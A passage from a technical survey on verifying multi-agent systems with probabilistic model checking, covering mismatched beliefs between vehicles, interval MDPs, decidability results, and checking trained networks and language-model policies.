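1. Each car builds a model of both cars and the pedestrian, using its own estimate of p.
2. It computes the best joint policy for that model, which specifies what both cars should do.
3. It carries out its own half of the policy.
4. The checker combines the halves that the cars really use with the true value of p, which leaves a Markov chain, and computes the probability that both cars get past the crossing without a crash.

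When the pedestrian is waiting at the edge, a car just before the crossing should go if p is below 0.5 and stop if it is above. Suppose the front car estimates p at 0.6 and the rear car estimates it at 0.4. The front car's plan is for both cars to stop, and the rear car's plan is for both to go. Neither plan contains a collision between the cars, so each would pass a check under its own assumption. But if the front car stops and the rear car moves forward in the same step, expecting the space ahead to clear, the rear car hits the front car.

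This can happen even when the front car is right to stop, as it is if the true value is 0.75. The rear car's estimate is then wrong, and so is its assumption that the front car shares it. Carr and colleagues connect this with reports of human drivers hitting autonomous vehicles from behind. The drivers saw an empty road and did not expect the vehicle to brake.

Carr and colleagues set p to 0.75 and tested 100 pairs of estimates. The success probability was highest when both estimates were above 0.5, even if they were inaccurate, because both cars then chose the right policy. Disagreement did not always cause a crash, and it did less harm when the front car was bolder, since a rear car that holds back leaves room for any mistake about the car ahead. Whether an estimate falls on the right side of a threshold therefore matters more than how accurate it is, and the same error can matter more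 in one car's estimate than in another's.

A second example, in which cars cross a city grid and have to avoid a roadworks crew, showed a similar pattern. If the leading car of two was right about where the crew was working, the pair had the best possible chance of success. Checking whether given policies fit together is also much faster than computing them. In the largest case, with 187,522 states, the check took 100 seconds, while computing the policies took 85 minutes.

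Carr and colleagues check a behaviour property, but their method could also cover a joint one, such as

`P<=0.01 [ F (front_stops & rear_expects_go) ]`.

The label `rear_expects_go` would come from the half of the rear car's plan that specifies actions for the front car. Neither car executes that half.

The simplest solution is to let the cars communicate. When Carr and colleagues let the planner use both cars' estimates, for every pair of estimates it found policies as good as the best ones above. If the cars can't communicate, the engineer can test each car against a range of assumptions that the others might hold, or give it a policy that works for a range of models.

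### Ranges instead of single probabilities

An interval MDP replaces each transition probability with a lower and an upper bound. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2026), in *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, give the equation for the highest probability of reaching a target T that a policy can guarantee:

V(s) = 1 if s is in T, and otherwise

V(s) = max over actions a of [ min over μ of Σ μ(s′) · V(s′) ], summing over next states s′.

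Here μ is any probability distribution over the next states that satisfies the bounds for state s and action a. The agent picks the best action, then an imaginary opponent, usually called nature, picks the worst probabilities allowed. For an unwanted event such as a crash, the maximum and minimum swap.

Suppose a car can go now or wait for a gap. It gets across safely with probability between 0.80 and 0.96 if it goes, and between 0.84 and 0.88 if it waits. Any other outcome has value 0.

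- Go: 0.80 × 1 + 0.20 × 0 = 0.80
- Wait: 0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 0 = 0.84

The car should wait, and 0.84 is guaranteed. An ordinary MDP with the midpoints of the ranges would favour going, by 0.88 to 0.86.

Nature's choice is still easy to compute with more than two next states. The checker first gives every next state its lower bound. It then assigns the remaining probability from the worst state to the best, filling each up to its upper bound until none remains. The rest is value iteration as before. PRISM and Storm both implement this method, according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026).

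The method also suits joint properties, because the ranges can apply to the facts while the agent's own assumptions stay fixed.

However, ranges only cover transitions that the engineer put into the model. If nobody thought of a pedestrian turning back halfway, that transition has probability zero in every version of the model, so the worst case doesn't include it.

### Strategies that tolerate disturbed probabilities

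A strategy may meet a requirement with nothing to spare. Berthon, Katoen and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems*, give the example of two companies on a river, each of which can treat its wastewater or discharge it untreated. If the water quality is normal and only one company treats its waste, the quality becomes high or low with probability 0.5 each. If both do, it becomes high. The formula

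`<<company1>> P>=0.5 [ X high ]`

is therefore true, because company 1 can treat its waste whatever the other does. Now let every probability in the model be off by up to 0.05. The 0.5 could really be 0.45, so the formula fails. The two companies together can still guarantee high quality with probability 0.95.

Berthon and colleagues study such questions for groups of agents that see only part of the state and have limited memory. Besides independent errors of up to ε, they allow errors that share a cause. In a second version of the river, an unknown x between 0 and 0.25 affects two transitions. If only one company treats its waste, normal water becomes high with probability 0.5 + x, and high water stays high with probability 0.75 − x. The probability that the water is high after two steps is then

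(0.5 + x) · (0.75 − x),

which never falls below 0.375. If the two probabilities could vary independently over the same ranges, the worst case would be 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. That result is too pessimistic, because it needs x to be 0 in one step and 0.25 in the next. In the same way, independent ranges for a van driver could make the driver patient in one square and aggressive in the next, whichever is worse for the car.

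As written, the definition requires the formula to be true for each allowed set of probabilities, but the group could use a different strategy for each set. A car that does not know the probabilities needs one strategy that works for all of them.

The paper proves how hard these problems are but provides no tool, and it describes some related robust methods as not yet ready for multi-agent systems. A working implementation by He and Parker handles ranges in two-player games, but the players in those games see the whole state.

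### From data to a range for the result

Schnitzer and colleagues describe the usual way to get the ranges, which is to count how often each action led to each next state and compute a confidence interval for each probability. A common choice is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) reports to be tighter than the intervals in some earlier work. If all the intervals contain the true probabilities with confidence 1 − δ, the guarantee computed from them also holds with confidence 1 − δ.

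In the junction model, vehicle A goes while wrongly confident with probability 0.3 times the share of assertive vehicles. Suppose 20 of 100 observed vehicles were assertive. The estimated share is then 0.2, with a 95% interval from 0.127 to 0.292, which gives a probability of 0.06 with an interval from 0.038 to 0.088. The estimate meets a requirement of at most 0.07, but the interval extends above that limit, so the requirement is not established. If 200 of 1,000 vehicles were assertive, the interval would run from 0.053 to 0.068, and the requirement would pass.

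In *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (2025), Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues automate much of the process of getting from data to a verification result. Their tool, ULTIMATE, links several models, so that a probability computed in one becomes an input to another. In their main example, a robot helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. The robot cannot directly observe whether the person is comfortable, so it relies on a classifier. One model gives the probability that the classifier is right, and this probability becomes an input to a POMDP used to choose whether the robot should dress the person slowly or quickly. ULTIMATE estimates other inputs, such as how fast the robot picks up the coat, from recorded data, either by averaging or by updating a prior estimate.

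ULTIMATE shows which data a result depends on, but it passes on single values, not ranges. If three recorded pick-up times were 47, 92 and 61 seconds, the average would be 67 seconds. With random durations of the kind the model uses, and no failed attempts, the robot would then finish within 90 seconds with probability 0.74. If the true average were 90 seconds, the probability would be only 0.63. Three recordings are too few to tell these cases apart, and the output would not show this. Most of the external inputs listed for the case studies are also fixed in advance, not inferred. The published graphs help by showing how results change as some inputs vary, but an engineer who wants a guarantee still has to supply intervals.

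### What caution costs

A guarantee that covers every possibility may be too weak to use. He and Parker tested this on two robots that cross a grid against a deadline, by letting each uncertain probability vary by 0.01 in either direction. The figures are the sum of the two robots' success probabilities, so the highest possible value is 2:

| Grid and deadline | Exact probabilities | Worst case within ±0.01 | Loss |
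|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4, 4 steps | 1.55 | 1.50 | 3% |
| 8 × 8, 8 steps | 0.92 | 0.84 | 9% |
| 12 × 12, 12 steps | 0.49 | 0.40 | 18% |

The same small uncertainty costs more on a larger grid because nature can make things slightly worse at every step.

Learned models with more uncertain probabilities also need wider intervals, because all the intervals must be correct at once. With 1,000 uncertain probabilities, the standard method requires 99.995% confidence in each interval to give 95% confidence overall. The interval for the probability of wrongly confident driving, based on the 100 observations of vehicles at the junction, would then run from 0.02 to 0.12. For a state and action that nobody has observed, the interval runs from 0 to 1, and the worst-case analysis assumes that an adversary chooses what happens there.

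Using known relationships between transitions helps more than loosening the standards would. If several transitions depend on the same unknown, the engineer can pool their observations. Schnitzer and colleagues also use transitions that are related but not identical. In their example, a Mars rover communicates over two unreliable channels, and the probability of success at each position is a known mixture of the two reliabilities, v₁θ₁ + v₂θ₂. Every interval from the data rules out some pairs (θ₁, θ₂), and the remaining pairs narrow the probabilities even at positions the rover has never visited. Solving the resulting model exactly is very hard in general, so they use conservative approximations, which still gave substantially tighter ranges than independent intervals did.

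The gain depends on the assumed structure being right. Physics supports the assumption for a rover's radio, but an engineer modelling drivers would have to defend the claim that one number for "patience" governs behaviour at every junction.

*Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* (2025) also builds an interval MDP from counts, but the intervals do not have to contain the true probabilities. The guarantee comes afterwards, from a theorem about the procedure that selected the data and produced the policy. The method therefore doesn't need 1,000 intervals to be correct simultaneously, although new situations must still resemble those in the data.

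Choosing different intervals cannot correct for data collected in the wrong situation. A million recorded walks without a robot would make the pedestrian model very precise for walks without one, but it could still be wrong about how people walk near a robot. A cautious policy can also make its own model wrong by changing how others behave, as happened with the car that always waits for vans. Carr and colleagues point out that when an autonomous car slows down for people who might cross, drivers behind it may lose patience and overtake dangerously, and the people at the kerb may take the slowing as permission to cross.

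## Which of these checks can be computed, and for how large a system?

Replacing probabilities with ranges makes a check more cautious, but value iteration still works as long as the agent sees the whole state. Beliefs make a check harder to compute than ranges do. On an ordinary MDP, a linear program with one unknown per state gives the highest probability of reaching a target, so the time needed grows only polynomially with the number of states. The best policy needs no memory, because the current state contains everything relevant to the choice. An agent that cannot see the state has to base its choice on everything it has seen and done.

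### Why beliefs never run out

Suppose a car faces a van driver who is either patient or impatient. Waving makes an impatient driver patient with probability 1/2, and sounding the horn makes a patient driver impatient with probability 1/2. The driver gives no sign of either change. If p is the probability the car assigns to the driver being patient, waving changes it to p/2 + 1/2 and sounding the horn changes it to p/2.

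The driver starts out impatient, so p starts at 0. After two actions, p is 0 (horn, horn), 0.25 (wave, horn), 0.5 (horn, wave) or 0.75 (wave, wave). After n actions, p has 2^n possible values. The model has two states and two actions, but its belief MDP is infinite.

A theorem about probabilistic automata shows that no algorithm can always find the answer when the belief MDP is infinite.

### The proof from probabilistic automata

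A probabilistic automaton reads a word one letter at a time and moves at random among a finite number of states. Each letter a has its own table of transition probabilities, M_a. Let v be the row of starting probabilities, and let f be a column with a 1 for each accepting state and a 0 for each of the others. The automaton accepts the word a1a2…an with probability

v · M_a1 · M_a2 · … · M_an · f.

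The emptiness problem is to decide whether the automaton accepts any word with a probability above a threshold λ. No algorithm can do this for every automaton. A computer can try all words in order of length and will eventually find a suitable one if it exists. If none exists, the search goes on forever, and no general test can show that it is time to stop. According to *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic*, the smallest automata for which the literature directly states undecidability appear to have 25 states.

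The van driver is a small automaton of this kind, with "wave" and "horn" as letters and "patient" as the accepting state. Here the problem is easy, because enough waves bring the probability above any threshold below 1. To show that checking an agent is as hard as the emptiness problem in general, the proof turns an arbitrary automaton into an agent:

1. The letters become the agent's actions.
2. The agent sees only whether it has reached its target. Until then all its observations are the same, so a policy is simply a fixed list of actions, which is a word. (Tossing coins doesn't help, because the result is an average over words.)
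3. An extra action, "stop", leads from accepting states to the target and from all others to a dead end.

The agent can now reach the target with probability above λ exactly when the automaton accepts some word with probability above λ. An algorithm that could always check `P<=λ [ F target ]` over the policies available to this agent would therefore solve the emptiness problem, which no algorithm can do.

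Fu and colleagues use a reduction of this kind to prove that PETL is undecidable for uniform policies with unlimited memory, even with one agent. The formula in their proof contains no knowledge operator, so the undecidability comes entirely from limiting the agent to policies it could really follow.

Model checking can remain undecidable even when everyone's policy is fixed, if the property concerns a degree of belief. *Undecidable Cases of Model Checking Probabilistic Temporal-Epistemic Logic* proves this with a Markov chain, which involves no choices. At each step, the automaton reads a randomly drawn letter. The agent sees the letter but not the automaton's state. After a word w, the agent's belief that the automaton is in an accepting state equals the probability that the automaton accepts w. Deciding whether the agent can ever become more than 90% confident is therefore the emptiness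 problem with λ = 0.9.

Weakening the agent's memory helps only partly. If an agent sees nothing and knows only the time, its belief follows a single sequence, with one value per time step. But deciding whether the belief ever exactly equals a given value amounts to the Skolem problem, a question about number sequences that had been open since the 1930s when the paper appeared in 2015.

If the belief settles towards 0.9 and the threshold is 0.95, a checker can work out a time after which the belief stays below the threshold, and then only has to test the steps before that. If the threshold is exactly 0.9, the belief might cross it at any time, however late. Beauquier, Rabinovich and Slissenko proved in 2006 that a related logic is decidable except for a set of thresholds that can be made arbitrarily small.

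### What is decidable, and under what conditions

The table uses standard complexity classes. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, and in P^NP if a computer can solve it in polynomial time with a subroutine for NP problems. Problems in PSPACE can be solved with polynomial memory, and problems in EXPTIME can be solved in exponential time. "Hard" means at least as difficult as anything in the class, and "complete" means both hard and in the class.

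| Check | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| PCTL on an MDP | Policies may use the whole state | Polynomial time |
| PETL, original version | All policies, uniform or not | Same as PCTL |
| PETL | Uniform policies with unlimited memory, even for one agent | Undecidable |
| PETL | Uniform policies without memory | NP-hard, in P^NP |
| PCTLK | Markov chains only | Polynomial time, by translation to PCTL |
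| PRTL* | Full logic, even for one agent's beliefs and without guards | Undecidable |
| PRTL*, bounded fragment | No "until" or "always"; each "next" directly under a probability or path operator; fixed nesting depth | PSPACE-hard, in EXPTIME |
| PRTL*, long-run fragment | No guards; a fixed number of belief or trust operators, all for one agent, not nested and not inside P; along any run, their truth depends only on which states are possible | PSPACE-complete |
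| PRTL*, certainty fragment | Only "whenever ψ holds, the agent will, with a given probability, become certain of ψ", or the same for trust; ψ contains no beliefs or trust and stays true once true | Polynomial time |
| Belief programs | No deadline; the effects of actions do not depend on the state | Undecidable |
| Belief programs | No deadline; effects depend on the state, but the probabilities of outcomes do not, which excludes sensors | Undecidable |
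| Belief programs | No deadline; neither depends on the state | Left open in 2022 |
| Belief programs | Deadline; no P inside another P | Decidable |
| Knowledge and time, no probabilities | Agents remember everything | Decidable |
| Degrees of belief and time | Markov chain; one agent that remembers everything; "can its belief ever exceed c?" | Undecidable |
| Degrees of belief and time | Agent knows only the time and its current observation; "does its belief ever equal c?" | At least as hard as the Skolem problem |
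| Probabilities and time | One fixed chain with four states; formulas may multiply probabilities from different times | Undecidable |
| Probabilities and time | Formulas may make a claim about every set of times, with P applied to each set separately; they may also add probabilities | Undecidable |

The proof that PETL without memory is NP-hard is a reduction from satisfiability, the problem of finding truth values that satisfy every clause in a list, such as "x or not y or z". In Fu and colleagues' model, a clause is picked at random, and the agent then gives each variable a value without seeing which one was picked. The agent therefore has to use the same values for every clause, so it succeeds with probability 1 only if those values satisfy all the clauses.

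A given memoryless policy is quick to check, because fixing the policy reduces the Markov decision process to a Markov chain. The difficulty is the number of policies, which exceeds a billion with 30 classes of indistinguishable states and two actions in each. *Model Checking for Probabilistic Multiagent Systems* presents two algorithms for this case.

The decidable fragments of PRTL* omit much of what a safety engineer would want. The earlier property about Bob being confident and wrong,

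`P<=0.05 [ F (passive & B{Bob}>=0.8 active) ]`,

fits none of them. The F is a form of "until", the belief is inside a P, and 0.8 is not certainty. Changing F to X moves it into the bounded fragment, but it then covers only what Bob believes after the next step. That is enough for one round of the trust game but not for a long drive. Huang and colleagues trace the undecidable cases to probability that flows back and forth between states, so that an agent's belief may rise on one visit to a situation and fall on the next.

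### Setting a deadline

Most requirements in traffic have a natural time limit, and a limit makes the problem decidable. Liu and Lakemeyer prove this for belief programs by showing that only finitely many cases matter. Their coffee-seeking robot can start at position 0 or at any of the infinitely many positions to its left. With a deadline of two steps, these starting positions fall into three classes: position 0, position −1 and everything further left. Each class yields a finite POMDP that PRISM or Storm can check. From position 0, the robot has a 0.05 probability of becoming certain that it has found the coffee, and from the other positions it never becomes certain. The requirement that this probability be at least 0.05 fails because it must hold for every starting position.

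The result is exact up to the deadline but does not cover anything after it. The computation can still be large. With two actions and three possible observations per step, there are 6^10 histories of ten steps, or about 60 million.

### Limiting the agent's memory

If the agent's real controller has a fixed memory, the engineer can add that memory to the state and lose nothing. Remembering the last four observations, with three possibilities each, multiplies the number of states by up to 81.

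If the limit exists only to make the search finite, the agent can still achieve the probability reported for a goal, but a passing result for a hazard does not prove that the agent is safe, as with PETL. The search is also slow, as the PETL experiments showed even for policies without memory.

### Tracking only which states are possible

A checker can also ignore the probabilities in a belief and keep only the set of states that the agent cannot rule out. A model with n states has fewer than 2^n such sets, so the search is finite. In the van driver example, the infinitely many beliefs reduce to two sets, because the driver is certainly impatient until the car waves, and both moods remain possible forever afterwards.

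This is why knowledge is easier to check than degrees of belief. The sets determine exactly whether an agent can ever be certain of something, but not whether the car is 99% or 1% confident that the driver is patient, so a requirement with a threshold of 0.9 needs another method. Even so, the number of sets grows exponentially in the worst case, which fits the PSPACE result for the long-run fragment of PRTL*.

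### Bounding the belief space from both sides

Storm explores part of the belief MDP and returns a lower and an upper bound. A small example shows a common way to obtain such bounds. Suppose the car believes with probability 0.75 that the driver is patient. If the car goes, it succeeds only if the driver is patient. If it gives way, it succeeds with probability 0.6 whether or not the driver is patient. The best choice is to go, which succeeds with probability 0.75.

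Now suppose the tool stores values only for the beliefs 0, 0.5 and 1. At 0.5 the best choice is to give way, which is worth 0.6, and at 1 it is to go, which is worth 1. A belief of 0.75 is halfway between 0.5 and 1, so the tool gives it the average value, 0.8. The car would achieve this if somebody told it half the time that the driver was certainly patient, and otherwise left its belief at 0.5. Extra information cannot make the best policy worse, so 0.8 is an upper bound. For a lower bound, the tool can assume that the car follows a simple rule from here on, such as always giving way, which yields 0.6. Storing more beliefs narrows the gap between 0.6 and 0.8.

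If the property is a limit on a hazard, an upper bound below the limit proves that every policy based on the agent's observations is safe enough. A lower bound above the limit proves that some policy is not. If the limit lies between the two bounds, the tool has to refine them, and there is no guarantee that they will ever be close enough to decide.

Averaging is unreliable when the target is itself a belief. Suppose the property is that the car is at least 90% confident, and the car is 95% confident with no further chance to learn. The property holds with probability 1. But the tool would replace the belief 0.95 with a 90% chance of belief 1 and a 10% chance of belief 0.5, so it would report an upper bound of 0.9, which is below the true probability. For joint properties, it is safer to follow the exact beliefs as far as time allows, then count the unexplored runs as failures for the lower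 bound and as successes for the upper bound.

Volk and colleagues' POMDP version of the orchard game has 22,469 states, 44,954 transitions and 546 observations. The players cannot see how much fruit is left on the trees, only which kinds they can still pick. Storm's two bounds on the winning probability meet at 0.63135, the same value as when everything is visible, because a player can keep count of the fruit picked. In the variant with stolen fruit, a player can no longer be certain how much is left. That variant takes longer to check, but Volk and colleagues give no running times. The example shows that a POMDP with over 20,000 states can be solved almost exactly. But they attribute the tight result to a simple belief MDP, so it would be risky to expect the same where beliefs keep branching, as they do with the van driver.

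### Checking by simulation

Statistical model checking generates random runs, tests the property on each and reports the share that satisfy it. To be within ε of the true probability with confidence 1 − δ, it is enough to have

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

runs. Ramesh and Rao use 2,335 runs, for an error of at most 0.03 with 97% confidence. The number of states does not appear in the formula.

Simulation suits degrees of belief well because each run follows a single history, so the program applies Bayes' rule once per step instead of computing every belief that could arise. On the junction model, the program could record in each run whether vehicle A went, how confident it was and whether vehicle B was assertive, with little extra computation.

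The guarantee is statistical and weakens quickly for rare events. An error of 0.03 is too large to verify that a probability is at most 0.01, and reducing the error to 0.001 would take about 2.1 million runs. If 2,335 runs contain no confident mistakes, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the probability of such a mistake is below about 0.0013. Each run has to end, so the property needs a deadline. The program also needs a policy to simulate. If it makes open choices at random, the result is an average and may be far from the worst case.

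### More agents and deeper nesting

The number of global states can grow exponentially with the number of agents. Ramesh and Rao's running times for their epidemic model, each for 2,335 runs, show what this costs when the program tests a knowledge operator exhaustively and when it tests only a sample of states:

| Agents | One operator, exhaustive | Two operators, exhaustive | Two operators, sampled |
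|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 s | 3 s | 0.5 s |
| 15 | 5 s | 2 min | 0.8 s |
| 20 | 2 min | 78 min | 1.3 s |
| 25 | 46 min | 47 h | 1.9 s |
| 30 | 16 h | Over 500 h | 3.5 s |

Adding five agents makes checking one operator take 13 to 23 times as long. Sampling avoids this growth but is less accurate, especially with two operators.

A better model might have avoided the choice between a slow check and an inaccurate one. The agents in this epidemic are interchangeable, so one agent's knowledge depends only on its own health and how many of the other 29 are susceptible, infected or recovered. That leaves 3 × 465 = 1,395 combinations, instead of 3^30, or about 200 trillion. Tools can make some reductions like this automatically. Storm removed 95% of the orchard model's states by merging those that behave alike. When the model includes beliefs, Storm can merge only states that also agree on every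 belief in the property. Vehicles at a junction are harder to merge because it matters which vehicle is where.

Nested knowledge takes little extra computation to check when knowledge depends only on the current state, as in PETL. Checking "A knows that B knows" takes one more pass over the classes of indistinguishable states than checking "B knows". Nested degrees of belief are harder to check if agents remember the past, because what A believes about B's belief depends on everything B may have seen. For the bounded fragment of PRTL*, Huang and colleagues' algorithm therefore builds a larger model whose states record the past observations of all the agents. With three possible observations per agent and step, two agents can have 59,049 joint histories after five steps, and four agents can have 3.5 billion. The algorithm can then evaluate a nested belief from the inside out, much like nested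 knowledge. The complexity result assumes a fixed depth of nesting, so it doesn't show how the amount of computation would grow with depth.

In an interactive POMDP, the agents' models of each other are part of the hidden state, and the number of models can grow exponentially with the depth of nesting. For example, if a car considers five possible models of a van, each of which contains five possible models of the car, and so on, three levels involve 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 models.

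## Can the method be applied to learned agents and language models?

The agents discussed so far have had policies that somebody could write down, and many have had beliefs that a checker could look up or compute. A trained neural network has neither in readable form, because its policy is spread over thousands or billions of numerical weights, and no weight is labelled with a belief. Checking what such an agent does is therefore a separate task from checking what it believes about other agents. Working tools exist for checking behaviour. Several partial methods exist for checking beliefs, but nobody appears to have connected them to a probabilistic model checker.

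### Building a Markov chain from a trained policy

A model checker doesn't need to understand a network. It only needs to know which action the network picks in each state. The engineer describes the environment as an MDP, and a program explores it together with the network:

1. It gives the network the initial state and receives an action.
2. It looks up in the MDP which states that action can lead to, and with what probabilities.
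3. It repeats this for every new state until no more turn up.

The result is the Markov chain for that policy, on which Storm can compute PCTL probabilities. The program builds only the states that the policy reaches, which can save a lot of memory. COOL-MC, a tool published in 2022, does this for single agents trained by reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards).

*Turn-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model Checking* (Gross, 2025) extended the tool to several agents. A variable in the state records whose turn it is, and a wrapper passes the state to that agent's network, so all the networks together act as one policy. In one test, three trained agents collect coins on a 4 × 4 grid, and a collision ends the game. Storm computed a collision probability of 0.36 on a chain with only 199 states.

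In a simplified Pokémon battle, the chain was much smaller than the full model. With 20 hit points and one healing potion left, agent 1 uses its potion with probability 0.65. The chain used to compute this probability had 6,720 states and took 401 seconds to build and check. The full MDP had 31.5 million states, and checking it ran out of memory. When the battle started from 100 hit points, the new method had not finished after 24 hours. In a simple gambling game, the new method handled over 100 agents, while the full model could be checked with at most 23.

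This comparison makes the method look somewhat better than it is, because the full MDP covers every policy the agents could follow and the chain covers only the one they learned. If the agents train further, the check has to be repeated. The figure of 0.36 also applies only to these three networks playing each other, and any of them might collide far more often with an unfamiliar agent. Each agent sees the whole state, and the chain does not represent what each agent expects the others to do. The chain therefore cannot show whether agents collide because each expects the other to move aside.

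### Language models that choose the actions

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, put a language model in the place of the trained network. An encoder I turns the state s into a written prompt, and a parser O turns the reply into an action, so the policy is

π(s) = O(f(I(s))),

where f is the language model. The check covers the prompt and the parser as well as the model. If the parser finds no valid action in the reply, it falls back on a default action or reports an error.

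They tested five small open models on three tasks: driving a taxi without running out of fuel, crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, and trading shares without going bankrupt. The table gives the probability of failure, with a policy trained by reinforcement learning for comparison.

| Policy | Runs out of fuel | Falls into the water | Goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 | 0.98 | No result in 5 hours |
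| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 | 0.97 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 | 0.96 | 0 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |

Mistral never reaches the goal, though it seems to have mastered the lake. Its chain has only four states and ten transitions, but the start and the goal are in opposite corners of a 4 × 4 grid, so any route between them includes at least seven squares. The counts fit a model that answers "up" on every square. The edge of the grid blocks that move, and the agent slides back and forth along the top row, where there are no holes. A second query, `P=? [ F goal ]`, would have returned 0 and exposed the problem.

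The zeros for the taxi also need careful interpretation. DeepSeek-R1 gave two invalid answers in a chain of six states, so its result depends partly on the fallback. The two kinds of policy also had different tasks, because the prompt mentioned only the fuel and the filling station, whereas the reinforcement-learning policy had been rewarded for carrying passengers.

Nearly all the running time is spent waiting for the language model. Llama took 678 seconds for the 691 states of the share-trading task, or about a second per state. At that rate, a chain as large as the mine-hunting boat's model would take three days. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, took over four hours for the 17 states of the lake task.

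The failure rates are no guide to today's much stronger models, but three restrictions of the method would remain with any model:

- Somebody has to write the environment in PRISM's language. That is easy for a frozen lake and very hard for an agent that reads email and browses the web.
- The researchers fixed the random seeds so that a prompt always gets the same reply. Language models in use normally sample their replies, so the check covers one policy out of many. With access to the model's probabilities, each state could branch over several actions. Repeated sampling would give estimates of these probabilities instead, and the engineer could put their confidence intervals into an interval MDP.
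- The prompt contains only the current state. A working language-model agent usually reads a transcript of what has happened so far, and adding the transcript to the state would create a new state for every possible history.

### Agents with memory

An agent without memory can't build up a picture of anyone, unless the state already summarises the evidence. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, verify systems of agents that do remember. At each step, an agent's network receives an observation o and a hidden state h, which is a list of numbers carried over from the step before. It returns an action a and an updated hidden state:

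r(o, h) = (a, h′).

A run of the system records the state of the environment and the hidden states of all the agents. Hidden states can take infinitely many values, so the checker translates the networks and the environment into linear constraints instead of listing states one by one. A solver then looks for a run that violates the requirement. This always gives an answer for requirements with a time limit. Without a time limit, the problem is undecidable in general, so the method searches for runs that loop forever, or for a condition that stays true at every step and rules out a violation.

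The environment in this framework has open choices but no probabilities, so the method can determine whether a bad run exists but not how likely it is. The formulas also refer only to the environment. Hosseini and colleagues remark that hidden states would be trivial to include. This is true of the logic, but it is hard to know what the numbers in the hidden state h mean.

The basic statements of the logic are linear inequalities, such as "the speed is at most 10". Suppose somebody found weights w such that the weighted sum w·h is at least c exactly when a car expects the van to yield. The logic could then express this belief as a linear inequality, and the solver could look for a run in which the car enters the junction, w·h is at least c, and the van does not yield. Nobody has yet found such weights for a belief of this kind and shown that they represent the belief.

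### Asking the agent

With a language model, the simplest way to find out about its beliefs is to ask. Imagine that one drives vehicle A in the junction model. What A has seen after at most two looks comes down to six combinations of slowing and keeping speed. For each combination, a program could ask the model what it would do and, in a separate prompt, how likely B is to be yielding. Twelve replies would be enough to complete the model, and PRISM could then compute

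`P=? [ F (act=1 & stated_belief>=0.9 & kind=2) ]`,

the probability that A goes in front of an assertive B after stating at least 90% confidence that B will yield. The encoder would have to keep B's true type out of the prompt. The check is small enough for an afternoon's work, yet no one seems to have published one like it.

Its weakness is that the stated probability may have played no part in the decision. A model that outputs "60%" and goes may have a low threshold, or it may have gone for an unrelated reason. An engineer can partly test for this by changing the evidence and checking whether the stated probability and the action change together. Model checking can also provide correct answers for testing what language models write. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* (Gross et al., 2026) uses it this way to test explanations.

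The timing of the question matters too, because a joint property depends on the belief the agent held when it acted. A model asked after a crash must separate what it believed when it acted from what it has learned since. *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem* (2026) tests a related ability by generating dialogues in which the speakers change their minds at planned turns, then asking language models questions such as what a speaker believed before turn 5.

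### Inferring beliefs from actions

An outside observer can also work backwards from what an agent does. Inverse planning, as this is called, applies Bayes' rule to beliefs and goals together:

P(belief, goal | action) ∝ P(action | belief, goal) · P(belief, goal).

Suppose that a careful car enters the junction with probability 0.9 if it expects the van to yield and 0.1 if it doesn't, and that both expectations are equally likely beforehand. Seeing it enter raises the probability that it expected the van to yield from 0.5 to 0.9. Now suppose that half of all cars are reckless and enter with probability 0.9 whatever they expect. Seeing a car enter then raises that probability only to 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64.

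This method works for drivers and for other companies' vehicles, whose inner workings engineers cannot inspect. For joint properties, however, it is nearly circular. An engineer who assumes that the car is careful will conclude, each time it enters, that it was probably confident, so the check will never reveal a reckless car. It is safer to infer the belief from earlier actions, such as creeping forward or braking, and then check the later decision against it.

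### Reading beliefs from the internal state

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) examines the internal computations of language models as they answer questions about what characters in a story believe. In each story, two characters fill two containers with different drinks, and the model must say what one character believes a container holds.

Their main method is to copy internal activity from one story into another. Suppose the right answer to story 1 is "coffee", the second drink it mentions. In story 2 the right answer is "tea", the first drink mentioned there. The researchers ran Llama-3-70B on both stories, copied the activity at the last word of the prompt from story 2 into story 1, and watched how the answer changed:

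- Copying at a layer after the 56th changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. By then the model has retrieved the drink itself.
- Copying at a layer between the 34th and the 52nd changed it to "beer", which is the first drink in story 1 and the right answer to neither story. At this stage the model holds only a pointer to "the drink mentioned first", which it later uses to look back and fetch the word.

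This is stronger evidence than a model's own report, because the researchers altered the internal state and correctly predicted a surprising answer. It also shows how a simple reading could go wrong, since someone who searched layer 40 for the word "coffee" would be looking for something the model had not yet retrieved.

The experiments used stories that followed a template, and only questions that the model answered correctly. The stories were about characters in a text, so the results don't show whether a language-model agent represents its expectations of a live partner in the same way. Model checking would also require the reading of those expectations to be correct in every reachable state, including strange ones that no experiment covered.

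### Keeping the beliefs in a separate tracker

The remaining option is to keep a record of who has seen and heard what outside the language model. Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, did this to find out why language models fail tests of theory of mind. Their system, PDDL-MIND, uses a planning language in which every action has preconditions and effects. Opening a cupboard, for instance, requires being next to it and reveals what is inside. The system works in four steps:

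1. The language model translates the opening of a story into a formal initial state.
2. It translates the rest into a list of actions, such as moving, opening, grabbing and telling.
3. An ordinary program carries out the actions, skips any whose preconditions fail, and records the state after each one, including who has seen which object and heard which remark.
4. The language model answers the question with this record in front of it.

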